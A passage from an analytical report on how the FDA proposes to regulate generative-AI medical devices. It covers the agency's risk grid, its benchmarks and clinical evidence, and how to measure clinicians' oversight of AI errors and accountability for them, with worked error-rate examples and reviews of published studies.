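FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that the application's second purpose was to establish a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes later without a new submission. Software built on language models needs this flexibility in practice, but each change could alter the mistakes clinicians have to look for.

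### Where supervision lowers the assumed risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It imposes no requirements. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change in it, sets no expectations for evidence, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the ideas. But the paper does show how the agency is thinking about supervision.

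The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), list four positions on this second axis:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
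- information that directs action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

In the last two positions, software that prescribes a drug under a clinician's supervision sits one step below software that prescribes alone, because supervision lowers the assumed risk. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the standard method of assessing device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On that reading, less oversight means a higher probability that a wrong output will injure someone.

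The FDA is also considering placing functions that patients use themselves higher on the other axis, because patients are less able to judge an output. It may do the same for laboratory, measurement and signal-processing functions, where even a professional often cannot verify the basis of a result. Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), trace this reasoning to the fourth criterion for decision support. They note that the agency also raises the case of generalists using tools in place of specialists.

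Innolitics reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA would not treat an output as less directive if it added "talk to your doctor." The FDA would also judge a chatbot on realistic whole conversations, Innolitics reports, because a conversation that starts with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

A supervising clinician is a much better safeguard than a disclaimer, but how much better has to be measured. If *e* is the share of a device's actions that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that the clinician stops, the share of actions that are wrong and reach patients is *e*(1 − *d*). If a supervised device is wrong 4% of the time, an autonomous one doing the same job is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are equally harmful, the supervised device is safer only when clinicians stop more than three-quarters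 of its errors. The supervised device would be in the lower position on the grid whatever the value of *d*.

This might matter little if supervised devices had to meet nearly the same standard of evidence as autonomous ones. Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not said what scrutiny devices in each part of the grid would face, so we don't know how much less evidence a supervised device would need.

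UpDoc predates the grid, but one of the FDA's examples is similar to UpDoc. Innolitics reports that advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin ranks high on the consequences axis even when the software only provides information.

### Ten benchmarks and five kinds of clinical evidence

The FDA's idea is to test these devices before sale much as medicine assesses doctors, first with the equivalent of board exams and then with something like supervised practice. The agency calls the exams benchmarking and proposes ten elements for them, and a manufacturer would use the ones that suit its product. Innolitics lists all ten, with examples of what each would examine.

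| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Whether the device sends urgent cases for care in time, without sending everybody |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift in long conversations, without refusing too much |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
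| Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, and conclusions reached too early |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Suitability for the user's health literacy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Robustness | Consistent answers when testers repeat or rephrase a question |
| Subgroup performance | Results across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
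| Agentic competence | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions |

Two of these elements concern the person overseeing the device. The communication element includes automation bias, presumably because a device's wording affects how readily people accept its answers. The element for agentic systems, which carry out several steps on their own, includes checkpoints where a person must approve an action. As with an override button, confirming that a checkpoint exists does not show whether clinicians use it well.

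The FDA wants manufacturers to test the finished product as people will use it, not just the language model inside. This helps because the interface strongly affects whether a user can spot a mistake. But a supervised arrangement also includes the person supervising the product.

After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the agency suggests five approaches. They demand increasing rigour and expose patients to more risk:

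- retrospective evaluation
- shadow deployment, another name for a silent trial
- standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play the patients
- clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases
- a prospective study, which may be randomised.

Clinician adjudication looks most like oversight, so the two are easily confused. An adjudicator knows that the job is to find faults and has time set aside to do it, while a supervising doctor has patients waiting and may have seen the device get the last 200 cases right. The adjudicator's success at finding errors is therefore weak evidence of how well the doctor would find them. Measuring oversight does require knowing how often the device errs, which adjudication estimates.

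A prospective study is the natural way to observe how clinicians supervise a device, provided the study's designers record how clinicians respond to wrong outputs. The FDA says manufacturers might not need one in every case, which is reasonable for a low-risk information tool. But if a device's safety case depends on a clinician catching its errors, skipping the study could mean the device goes on sale before anyone has observed how clinicians supervise it.

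The proposed standard of comparison has a similar limitation. Axios, in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, reports that the agency suggested comparing a device with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Neither comparison would show how much a supervisor contributes, because that requires comparing a supervised device with the same device unsupervised.

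As Innolitics describes them, none of the ten elements or five approaches specifically measures how many errors a supervising clinician catches, though a manufacturer could build that measure into several of them. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA does raise a related question about agentic AI, asking whether fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation or oversight.

A more basic difficulty, according to Lenz, is that the FDA has not discussed how to write design inputs for devices whose outputs vary. Design inputs are the written requirements a product has to meet, and manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from them. A minimum rate at which the supervising clinician must catch errors could be one such requirement, if somebody decided to set it.

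### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. It mentions that manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs, and someone could watch for drift, a decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

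Innolitics strongly favours reducing premarket testing in exchange for more monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product in one population, months before launch, and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. It also acknowledges that the change would save companies money before they have any revenue, and its clients are such companies. The technical part of the argument is sound, particularly for products built on another company's language model, because that model may change without the manufacturer's involvement.

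The objection is that patients bear the uncertainty in the meantime. The trade also might not happen. Lenz recalls that the FDA has offered it in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

With this trade, the FDA could give up some certainty before sale and still learn nothing about human oversight afterwards. Repeating the benchmarks and watching for drift both concern the device. Only the sample review involves real cases, and its reviewers would judge inputs and outputs. They could also learn about oversight if the data showed what the treating clinician did with each output. For instance, a reviewer who finds a wrong insulin instruction could check whether the clinician had corrected it, how quickly, and whether the patient had already followed it.

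Innolitics reports that the FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. The agency would accept a language model as a judge of test results if the model met the same standards of independence as a human judge. These systems could review far more cases than people can, but they would also need to be tested, for the same reason that clinicians do.

### What commenters asked for

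The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, in *GenAI*, counted more than 500 submissions, with widely differing advice.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a product on it. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems, opposes treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It argues that the consequences axis should follow the path from output to clinical action, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer."

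The Chamber is right that the path matters. An app that prepares questions for next month's appointment is less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose tonight. But a manufacturer can state in an application that a qualified reviewer is present without running a test. The arbitrators in the London breast-screening study were present and well qualified, and they still dismissed some correct warnings. If the FDA adopted the Chamber's proposal as written, a product could earn a lower risk rating from its reviewer's credentials, with no figure for how many errors that reviewer catches. Elsewhere the Chamber calls "meaningful human oversight" relevant to how much evidence a device needs, and the FDA could use that phrase to ask manufacturers for this figure.

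The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to general claims of "competency", a term it thinks could suggest that a system has human-like ability. It also asks for examples of when a shadow deployment would be enough evidence. A shadow deployment might be enough to test the software's accuracy, but not its supervision.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. A manufacturer can run the benchmarks, but it needs a hospital's participation to measure how that hospital's clinicians respond to errors during a night shift.

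Respondents to an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in real-world use had the same disagreement. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices go on sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. In the discussion paper, the FDA again asks how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

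Formal policy may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. For example, it accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. If generative AI follows the same course, clearances such as UpDoc's will set expectations for the next applicants well before the FDA decides what evidence of supervision it wants.

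## How oversight and accountability can be measured

Researchers can measure human oversight by counting how many wrong AI outputs clinicians correct and how many correct ones they wrongly override. Accountability is harder to quantify, but a hospital can test whether its staff could trace an AI-related error, explain it and correct it.

### What review adds and what it costs

The formula for supervised devices, *e*(1 − *d*), counts only the AI errors that clinicians miss, where *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the error detection rate. A full count also needs the wrongful override rate, *w*, which is the share of correct outputs that clinicians replace with a wrong decision. If clinicians always correct the errors they detect, the share of decisions still wrong after review is:

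*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces this total only if *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*/*e*.

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, and clinicians wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs.

| Error detection rate | AI errors missed | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 90% | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| 50% | 250 | 190 | 440 |
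| 38% (break-even) | 310 | 190 | 500 |
| 20% | 400 | 190 | 590 |

The share of the AI's errors that clinicians must catch to break even rises as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. At an error rate of 3%, it is about 65%. At 1%, review can't reduce the total number of errors, since clinicians who caught all 100 of the AI's errors in 10,000 cases would still introduce 198 by overriding 2% of its correct outputs. Clinicians may well override a very reliable tool less often, but this has to be measured.

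The formula also treats all wrong decisions as equally harmful. If a missed AI error does five times as much harm as a wrongful override, the break-even rate in the example falls from 38% to 7.6%. Researchers should choose the weights for each kind of harm before they see the results.

Clinicians may not always correct the errors they detect, particularly if they send the case back to the AI. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems work through 300 patient cases in stages, with only the information available at each stage. They then compared different kinds of feedback on 150 first errors that physicians had rated. A bare instruction to reject the decision and reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while feedback that stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason resolved 73.6%.

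If those rates applied to the 10,000 cases, clinicians who detected 90% of the errors but only told the AI to reconsider would end with about 578 wrong decisions, more than with no review. Full corrections would reduce the total to about 359. Even that figure may be too low, because Chen and colleagues found new potentially unsafe elements after 30.2% of full corrections, compared with 19.7% of bare rejections. A study of oversight should therefore judge the final decision about the patient, not just whether the clinician rejected the AI's answer.

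### Why accuracy studies say little about detection

A study that reports only the joint accuracy of clinicians and AI combines *d* and *w* in one figure. In the example, 440 wrong decisions mean 95.6% accuracy. Clinicians reach that accuracy if they catch half the AI's errors and spoil 2% of its correct outputs, or if they catch only 12% of the errors and spoil none of the correct outputs.

Even when a study reports the two rates separately, it may contain too few errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. In a study of 300 cases, a tool with a 5% error rate produces about 15 wrong outputs. If clinicians catch 12 of the 15, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. The study therefore can't distinguish a fairly good safeguard from one that misses nearly half the errors.

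The usual formula for the number of wrong outputs needed to estimate a detection rate *d* within a margin of error *m* is 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*². Estimating a detection rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 246 wrong outputs. With an error rate of 5%, researchers would need about 4,920 unselected cases to obtain them. With an error rate of 1%, they would need 24,600.

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but a careful doctor tends to catch more errors than a hurried one. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of wrong outputs each clinician sees and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same clinician. If each clinician sees 20 wrong outputs and *ρ* is 0.05, the study needs 480 wrong outputs, or about 9,600 unselected cases.

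### Planting errors deliberately

Researchers can avoid such large studies by planting errors. Gan and Gan (2026) recommend this in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* for any kind of human checking where natural errors are too rare. The tester places known errors among otherwise verified cases, much as nuclear plants rehearse simulated emergencies and software testers insert faults. If half the outputs are wrong, a study needs only 492 cases to include 246 wrong ones, before any correction for clustering.

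The half of cases with correct outputs matters too, because a clinician who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan therefore combine the rates of caught errors and wrong overrides in a sensitivity index from signal detection theory, which measures how well a clinician distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, separately from their general readiness to object. A clinician who catches 50% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs scores about 2.1 on this index, as does one who catches 80% and wrongly overrides 11%. But in the 10,000-case example the first clinician would make 440 wrong decisions and the second 1,145, so a study should report both rates as well as the index.

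They calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases estimates the index with a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half the errors and has a 5% false-alarm rate. That is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one, but not to detect a slight decline from one year to the next.

A planted-error test measures only how well clinicians catch the kinds of error it contains. Chen and colleagues found that when their AI systems failed, they mostly omitted urgent actions or settled on a conclusion too early. A test of only obviously wrong diagnoses could therefore overstate how well clinicians would catch the errors that matter most.

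The proportion of errors in a test also affects its results. *RadCoT*, a study of AI software that checks radiology reports, warns that a test set full of errors may exaggerate a checker's usefulness in routine work. The same applies when clinicians do the checking. If they catch 80% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, about 98% of their overrides are right when half the outputs are wrong, but only 68% are right when 5% of outputs are wrong. Clinicians may also search more carefully in a test with many errors, since finding errors gives them a reason to keep looking.

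Ethics limits where researchers can plant errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to classify recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI that became less and less reliable. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. An ethics board approved the study, the physicians consented, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards.

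In live care, a planted error could harm a patient if the clinician missed it. A hospital could instead mix archived cases into the normal queue and keep decisions about them out of patients' records. This would still take clinicians' time and could delay care for current patients. Clinicians who know about the test may also check more carefully than usual, but testing them without their knowledge means testing them without their consent. Telling staff that planted cases will appear occasionally, but not when, seems a reasonable compromise.

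### Two criteria of success

Schlicker and colleagues describe two ways to judge whether oversight has succeeded. One requires clinicians and AI together to outperform the AI alone. The other requires them to do no worse than clinicians without AI.

The two criteria can give opposite answers. Suppose the AI alone is right in 95% of cases, clinicians alone in 90% and the team in 93%. The clinicians have made the AI's results worse, but patients are still better off than without the tool. Now suppose a fault cuts the AI's accuracy to 50% and the team's to 75%. The clinicians have corrected many of the AI's errors, but patients would be safer if the hospital switched the tool off.

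The comparison with AI alone helps a hospital decide whether a tool needs a reviewer. The comparison with clinicians alone matters more to a hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool. But a team can outperform clinicians alone without any oversight, since clinicians who accepted everything from the 95% tool would do better than their unaided colleagues.

Restricting the comparison to cases the AI gets wrong solves this problem. The AI alone scores zero on those cases, so the useful comparison is between clinicians' performance with and without its output. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) makes this comparison, using clinicians' treatment decisions without AI, with inaccurate AI predictions, and with an AI that withheld those predictions. It counts false positives and false negatives separately, which matters because an intervention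 can reduce one while increasing the other.

A strict test would require clinicians working with the AI to outperform both the AI alone and clinicians alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above taking over when the AI fails and detecting its errors. Synergy would be a high bar for a safeguard, because a reviewer can prevent serious harm without achieving it.

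Researchers can also make the comparison within a single group. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. When the final decision is wrong, these records show whether the doctor was right at first and then adopted the AI's wrong answer, or was wrong from the start, in which case more scepticism about the AI might not have helped.

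However, asking clinicians for an initial decision before they see the AI output changes how they work. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes clinicians think for themselves. Results from such a study may not apply to a hospital where the AI output appears first.

### Override rates, trust and more useful measures

The override rate, the share of all AI outputs that clinicians reject, is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because the same rate can accompany very different numbers of wrong decisions. If 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, clinicians who catch 90% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs reject 640 outputs and leave 240 wrong decisions. Clinicians who catch 33% and wrongly override 5% also reject 640, but leave 810 wrong decisions.

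Drug-safety alerts have the same problem. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode 92% of the alerts might have acted on all of the four or so significant ones, or on none of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists legitimate reasons to override an alert, including duplicate messages and known exceptions. An alert may also be faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* includes one that fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record, and its override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were.

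*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software development, recommends comparing how often a reviewer overrides a machine with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its outputs. But even if the two rates match, the reviewer may not have rejected the right outputs.

Trust surveys measure clinicians' attitudes, which may have little to do with how many AI errors they catch. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians' trust fell only slightly as the AI went from mostly right to always wrong. A better measure of calibrated reliance is the difference between how often clinicians accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. A clinician who rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones scores 88 percentage points, and one who accepts everything scores zero.

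Other measures help to explain a good or bad detection rate.

| Measure | What to record | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Time spent checking, compared with the time a competent reviewer needs | A long review may still be inattentive |
| Correction burden | Time and edits needed to put outputs right | Depends on the quality of the AI as well as the clinician |
| Escalation | Share of cases needing a specialist that clinicians passed on, and how many they passed on needlessly | Needs agreement on which cases required a specialist |
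| Time to notice a malfunction | Time and wrong outputs between the start of a fault and the first report | The start may be hard to date outside an experiment |
| Unaided ability | Detection without the AI, tested repeatedly over months or years | Takes clinicians away from patients |

Review time is most useful as a warning that a doctor may not have read everything they approved. A 500-word note takes about two minutes to read, so a doctor who approves it after ten seconds can't have read it all.

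Oversight can be measured by how long it takes to notice that a tool has malfunctioned. A detection rate for individual cases can miss this, because a doctor may correct several wrong outputs in a morning without realising that the tool itself has broken. If a tool handles 200 cases a day and a fault raises its error rate from 5% to 20%, it produces 30 extra errors a day, or 210 in a week. *From scanner to scalpel* treats whether clinicians and monitoring systems can recognise such a decline as a central question for AI in radiology and neurosurgery.

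*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes making several of these process measures main endpoints, alongside others. For kidney care, it proposes recording failures to escalate, the context of each override, and the time from a warning sign to an appropriate response. Patient outcomes such as hospital admissions would be used to confirm the results. Those outcomes take longer to appear and have many other causes, but a process improvement that never benefits patients would be a poor reason to keep a tool.

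### A proposal to test oversight itself

*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most general calls for oversight. Its framework for AI-generated dietary advice, VALID-Diet, states that "Oversight itself should be tested". Developers would first have to show that the nutritional calculations are right and the advice is safe. Researchers would then test whether dietitians detect and correct unsafe outputs, how often they override the AI appropriately and inappropriately, how they resolve disagreements, when they escalate, and how long this takes. The framework also suggests comparing AI alone, professionals alone and the two together where ethics permits, so that researchers could apply both criteria of success.

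Xu and colleagues applied the framework to a published system that generated 1,000 smoothie recipes for people with obesity or type 2 diabetes. About 80% of the recipes met the study's nutritional criteria, and about 199 did not. Review by a dietitian might have made the system acceptable for supervised use, but the original study did not evaluate professional workflow, so there was no evidence of how many of those 199 recipes a dietitian would reject.

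The framework requires evidence that oversight "reliably intercepts important errors" but sets no minimum detection rate. A single minimum for all tools would be hard to justify, since the necessary rate depends on how often a tool errs and how much harm its errors do. The framework's thresholds need calibration, as its authors acknowledge, and nobody has validated it prospectively.

All these measures also depend on agreement about which outputs are wrong. Chen and colleagues had three annotators with clinical backgrounds rate each sampled decision and asked senior physicians to settle the largest disagreements. A study that relies on one expert's answers could count a reasonable difference of opinion as a failure of oversight.

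### Whether anyone can trace the decision

To measure accountability, researchers can first take a sample of decisions influenced by AI and count how many have a record of the input, the model version, the output, the final decision and the person who made it.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the system creates an entry with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, the outputs, the outcomes and user feedback. Hospitals can add outcomes later, including what a clinician did after seeing the output. Four trial deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States produced more than 3.1 million records.

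In the Swiss deployment, the records showed that an intensive-care tool's predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results became older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Clinicians could not have seen this fault at the bedside, because no individual alert would have looked wrong to the doctor reading it.

Even a complete log may be impossible to interpret. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* distinguishes traceability (being able to establish what happened) from explainability (trying to establish why the model produced its output). Investigators need traceability even when the output can't be explained. For AI agents that take long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tamper-evident records from which authorised people can reconstruct decisions, including plans the agent rejected.

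The natural way to test traceability is to give the records to an uninvolved investigator and count how many decisions that person can reconstruct. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), which grades AI-assisted work outside medicine, gives its top traceability score only when an independent reviewer has done this. Hospitals could adopt the same rule.

How detailed a record needs to be depends on the setting. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option, so that reviewers can go through a missed diagnosis step by step. For patients who consult a chatbot between appointments, *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* says it is enough to establish what the patient understood, what clinical information the chatbot lacked and what the patient did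 next, without a full transcript. The paper also proposes measuring reversibility, or whether the decision can still be corrected when somebody discovers the problem.

### Whether anyone acts, and whether patients are told

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the meetings at which surgeons review deaths and complications without assigning blame, so that they can be used for AI-related errors. Each review would end with a corrective action, a named owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan. Reviewers would also count missing logs or an unknown model version as weaknesses that may need correcting. A hospital could then report the share of reviewed errors with a named owner and the share of corrective actions finished on time.

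The evidence for this method is still limited. Two clinicians, both apparently authors on the paper, classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Real incidents with incomplete records would be a harder test.

Naming an overseer doesn't always ensure oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. A hospital can check for this in a drill by giving staff a report of a simulated AI error and recording who acts, how soon, and whether that person has the authority to suspend the tool.

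Measures of what happens to patients are less developed. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* (Jacob, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on evaluating clinical AI and found a criterion on accountability and liability in 13. The resulting checklist covers whether responsibility for errors is clear and whether there is "proper recourse", but doesn't define how to measure either. Surveys cited in *Agentic systems in computational pathology* suggest that patients care about disclosure. In one US survey, 62.7% of respondents called notification of AI use very important, but this figure doesn't show how many want to be told when AI contributed to a mistake.

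Researchers could measure accountability directly by counting how many patients harmed by AI-related errors received an explanation, how many had their records and treatment corrected, and how many with a valid claim received compensation, and by recording how long each step took. A hospital that discovered only two such errors and handled both well would score 100%, however many it had missed. Researchers therefore need to report the score alongside the number of errors an independent audit found over the same period.

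## What published evaluations measure

Most published evaluations of clinical AI measure how accurate or fast clinicians are when they use it. Far fewer measure what happens to patients, how well clinicians handle the AI's mistakes, or whether anyone can trace and correct an error.

A study can fill one of these gaps and leave the others open. One randomised trial of asthma software counted children's flare-ups, which are a patient outcome. An experiment in a simulated intensive care unit recorded how often doctors accepted or overrode the AI's advice, which is relevant to oversight, but it involved no real patients. Neither result shows whether a hospital could explain a mistake to a family, which would be an accountability outcome.

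### 140 studies of people working with AI

Both studies appear in the scoping review by Strong and colleagues. Scoping reviews map what researchers have studied without estimating the size of an effect. The team searched four medical and scientific databases and Google Scholar for English-language work published between January 2015 and 27 October 2025. They found 17,463 records, read 269 papers in full and kept 140.

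Strong and colleagues included studies that presented original evidence about people sharing a healthcare task with an AI system, either by using its output in their own judgement or by checking and signing something it had drafted. They left out fully autonomous AI and technical work without clinical users. If researchers routinely measured oversight, those measurements should appear in the included studies.

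| Task | Studies | What researchers usually measured |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88 | Accuracy and similar measures, reading time |
| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | Users' opinions, workload and decision quality, with patient outcomes in four studies |
| Screening and triage | 20 | Detection, waiting times, use of resources |
| Administration and documentation | 11 | Whether staff found the tool useful and acceptable, with time savings in a few studies |

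The rows add up to 145 because some studies covered more than one task.

An error detection rate, the share of AI errors that clinicians catch, should be easiest to calculate in diagnosis, where researchers usually know the right answer. Strong and colleagues identified the main measure in 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable outcomes. It was accuracy in 39, sensitivity in 12, time or efficiency in 9, and agreement between readers in 6. The remaining 7 used the area under the curve, which summarises how well a test separates sick from healthy people across all possible thresholds. None of these categories is an error detection rate, though some of the studies may report one as a secondary result.

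In all 11 documentation studies, a person had to review the AI's output and sign it off, which makes these studies the closest to oversight in form. Nine used interviews, observation or written comments to find out how the tool fitted into people's work. Only four compared the output with a known correct answer. Strong and colleagues warn that such tools can create hidden checking work and encourage "passive checking", but interviews and measures of time saved cannot show how many errors the checking removed.

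Of the 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported favourable results. Strong and colleagues caution against reading this as an estimate of how well human-AI teams perform, because the favourable results include faster work and user acceptance as well as better decisions. A study could therefore report a favourable result even if users missed most of the tool's errors.

### Trust is easier to ask about than to observe

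Trust is the nearest thing to oversight that researchers have measured often. Of the 140 studies, 57 measured it explicitly, some in more than one way:

- 41 asked clinicians to rate their own trust, confidence or willingness to use the tool
- 19 used interviews, focus groups and similar methods
- 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI or changed their decisions
- 6 used calibration measures, which compare clinicians' reliance on the AI with whether it was right.

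About 12% of all the studies observed behaviour as a sign of trust, and about 4% measured calibration. The heart-sound experiment showed that self-ratings are a poor substitute.

Strong and colleagues also describe 11 studies as showing trust that matched the AI's competence. That is nearly twice the number of studies that used a calibration measure. The results they list for these 11 include higher accuracy and more appropriate agreement with the AI. But clinicians can become more accurate by following a good tool, even if they don't notice when it fails. Three of the 11 also reported some form of over-reliance or confirmation bias.

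Researchers know how to test human oversight, and a few have done so. One study in the review varied whether the software's recommendations were correct, and scored clinicians on whether they accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. Ten of the 57 trust studies described problems such as clinicians accepting incorrect recommendations or dismissing useful alerts.

### What a scoping review cannot show

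Strong and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies or pool their results, which is normal for a scoping review. Their figures cover what researchers chose to measure, so readers cannot use them to estimate what share of AI errors clinicians catch or to tell whether oversight works better in one specialty than another. Strong and colleagues also think the literature probably over-represents positive findings, though they did not test for publication bias.

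The search may have missed relevant work. It combined terms such as "human-AI collaboration" and "AI assist" with words for teamwork and interaction, so it might have missed a psychology experiment on automation bias that used none of those terms. The team also did not search specialised collections of unpublished reports, and a hospital that audited its clinicians' overrides might well have put the results in an internal report.

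Strong and colleagues count 27 studies that raised accountability and 31 that raised patient safety. Their main finding about governance is that researchers rarely built these issues into the main evaluation, but the review doesn't give the number of studies that did. It is good evidence that studies rarely measure oversight and accountability outcomes, but it doesn't prove that none have.

### Patient outcomes

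The four treatment studies that measured patient outcomes covered asthma flare-ups, deaths from sepsis, deaths after a heart procedure, and complications of brain surgery. One might expect randomised trials to measure such outcomes more often, because they are expensive and are usually meant to change practice.

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. In 46 of them, the primary endpoint was diagnostic performance, such as how many lesions doctors detected. Another 18 measured the management of care, such as how long patients' blood glucose stayed in the target range, and 15 measured patients' behaviour or symptoms, such as pain after surgery.

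The other seven measured clinical decisions. In one, showing oncologists an AI prediction of which patients were likely to die led to more conversations about serious illness. In another, an AI system identified patients with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke, but doctors prescribed no more blood thinners than before. Endpoints like these count how often clinicians act on the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, so they don't show how well clinicians oversee it.

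Of the 86 trials, 70 had a favourable result for the primary endpoint. Han and colleagues thought publication bias was likely, and 54 of the trials were single-centre.

In a more recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) started from products instead of studies and examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, which they describe as prospective, although they class four as retrospective in their table. Twelve devices had results posted on the trial register. Only three of the 34 had a patient-centred primary endpoint, such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function. Of the other trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect endpoint, and three measured processes such as workflow efficiency.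 Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

The title of that paper makes a stronger claim than its method supports. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names together with outcome terms. They could have missed trials that began after clearance or that the summaries did not mention. They also could not open every summary in full and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Their count of three is therefore a minimum, but other counts are also low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, and lists randomised trials for six.

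These figures concern patient outcomes and do not directly measure oversight. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record how closely a clinician supervises each device, so nobody can tell from their data whether the devices that depend most on supervision have better evidence than the rest.

Better patient-outcome trials would remove some of the need for oversight studies. If patients do better in a large trial with a supervised tool in ordinary care, the tool and its supervision together work under those conditions, and a hospital with similar conditions could reasonably adopt both. But the trial would not show whether the clinician's check contributed to the benefit. A hospital needs to know that before it cuts the time allowed for checking, or when an update changes how often the software is wrong.

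### Accountability outcomes

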